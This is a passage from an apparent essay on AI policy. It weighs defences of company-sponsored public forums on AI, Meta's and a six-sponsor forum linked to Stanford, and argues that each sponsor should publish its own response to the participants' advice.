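Defenders can also say that the realistic alternative to an advisory forum is no forum, with Meta's employees making the same decisions without hearing from the public. This is a fair reason to hold the forums, but a company should still say what it did with the advice.

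The newest reply is that several companies now share the sponsorship, so no single one can control the agenda. The six sponsors probably do restrain one another somewhat. PayPal, for instance, has little reason to approve a question designed to flatter Meta. But all six would like people to use AI agents, so none has much reason to ask whether people should. Shared sponsorship also makes it less clear who owes the participants an answer. The advice from the chatbot forum was clearly for Meta, but each sponsor of the industry-wide forum can leave the response to the other five. Stanford could prevent this at the next forum by requiring every sponsor to publish its own response.
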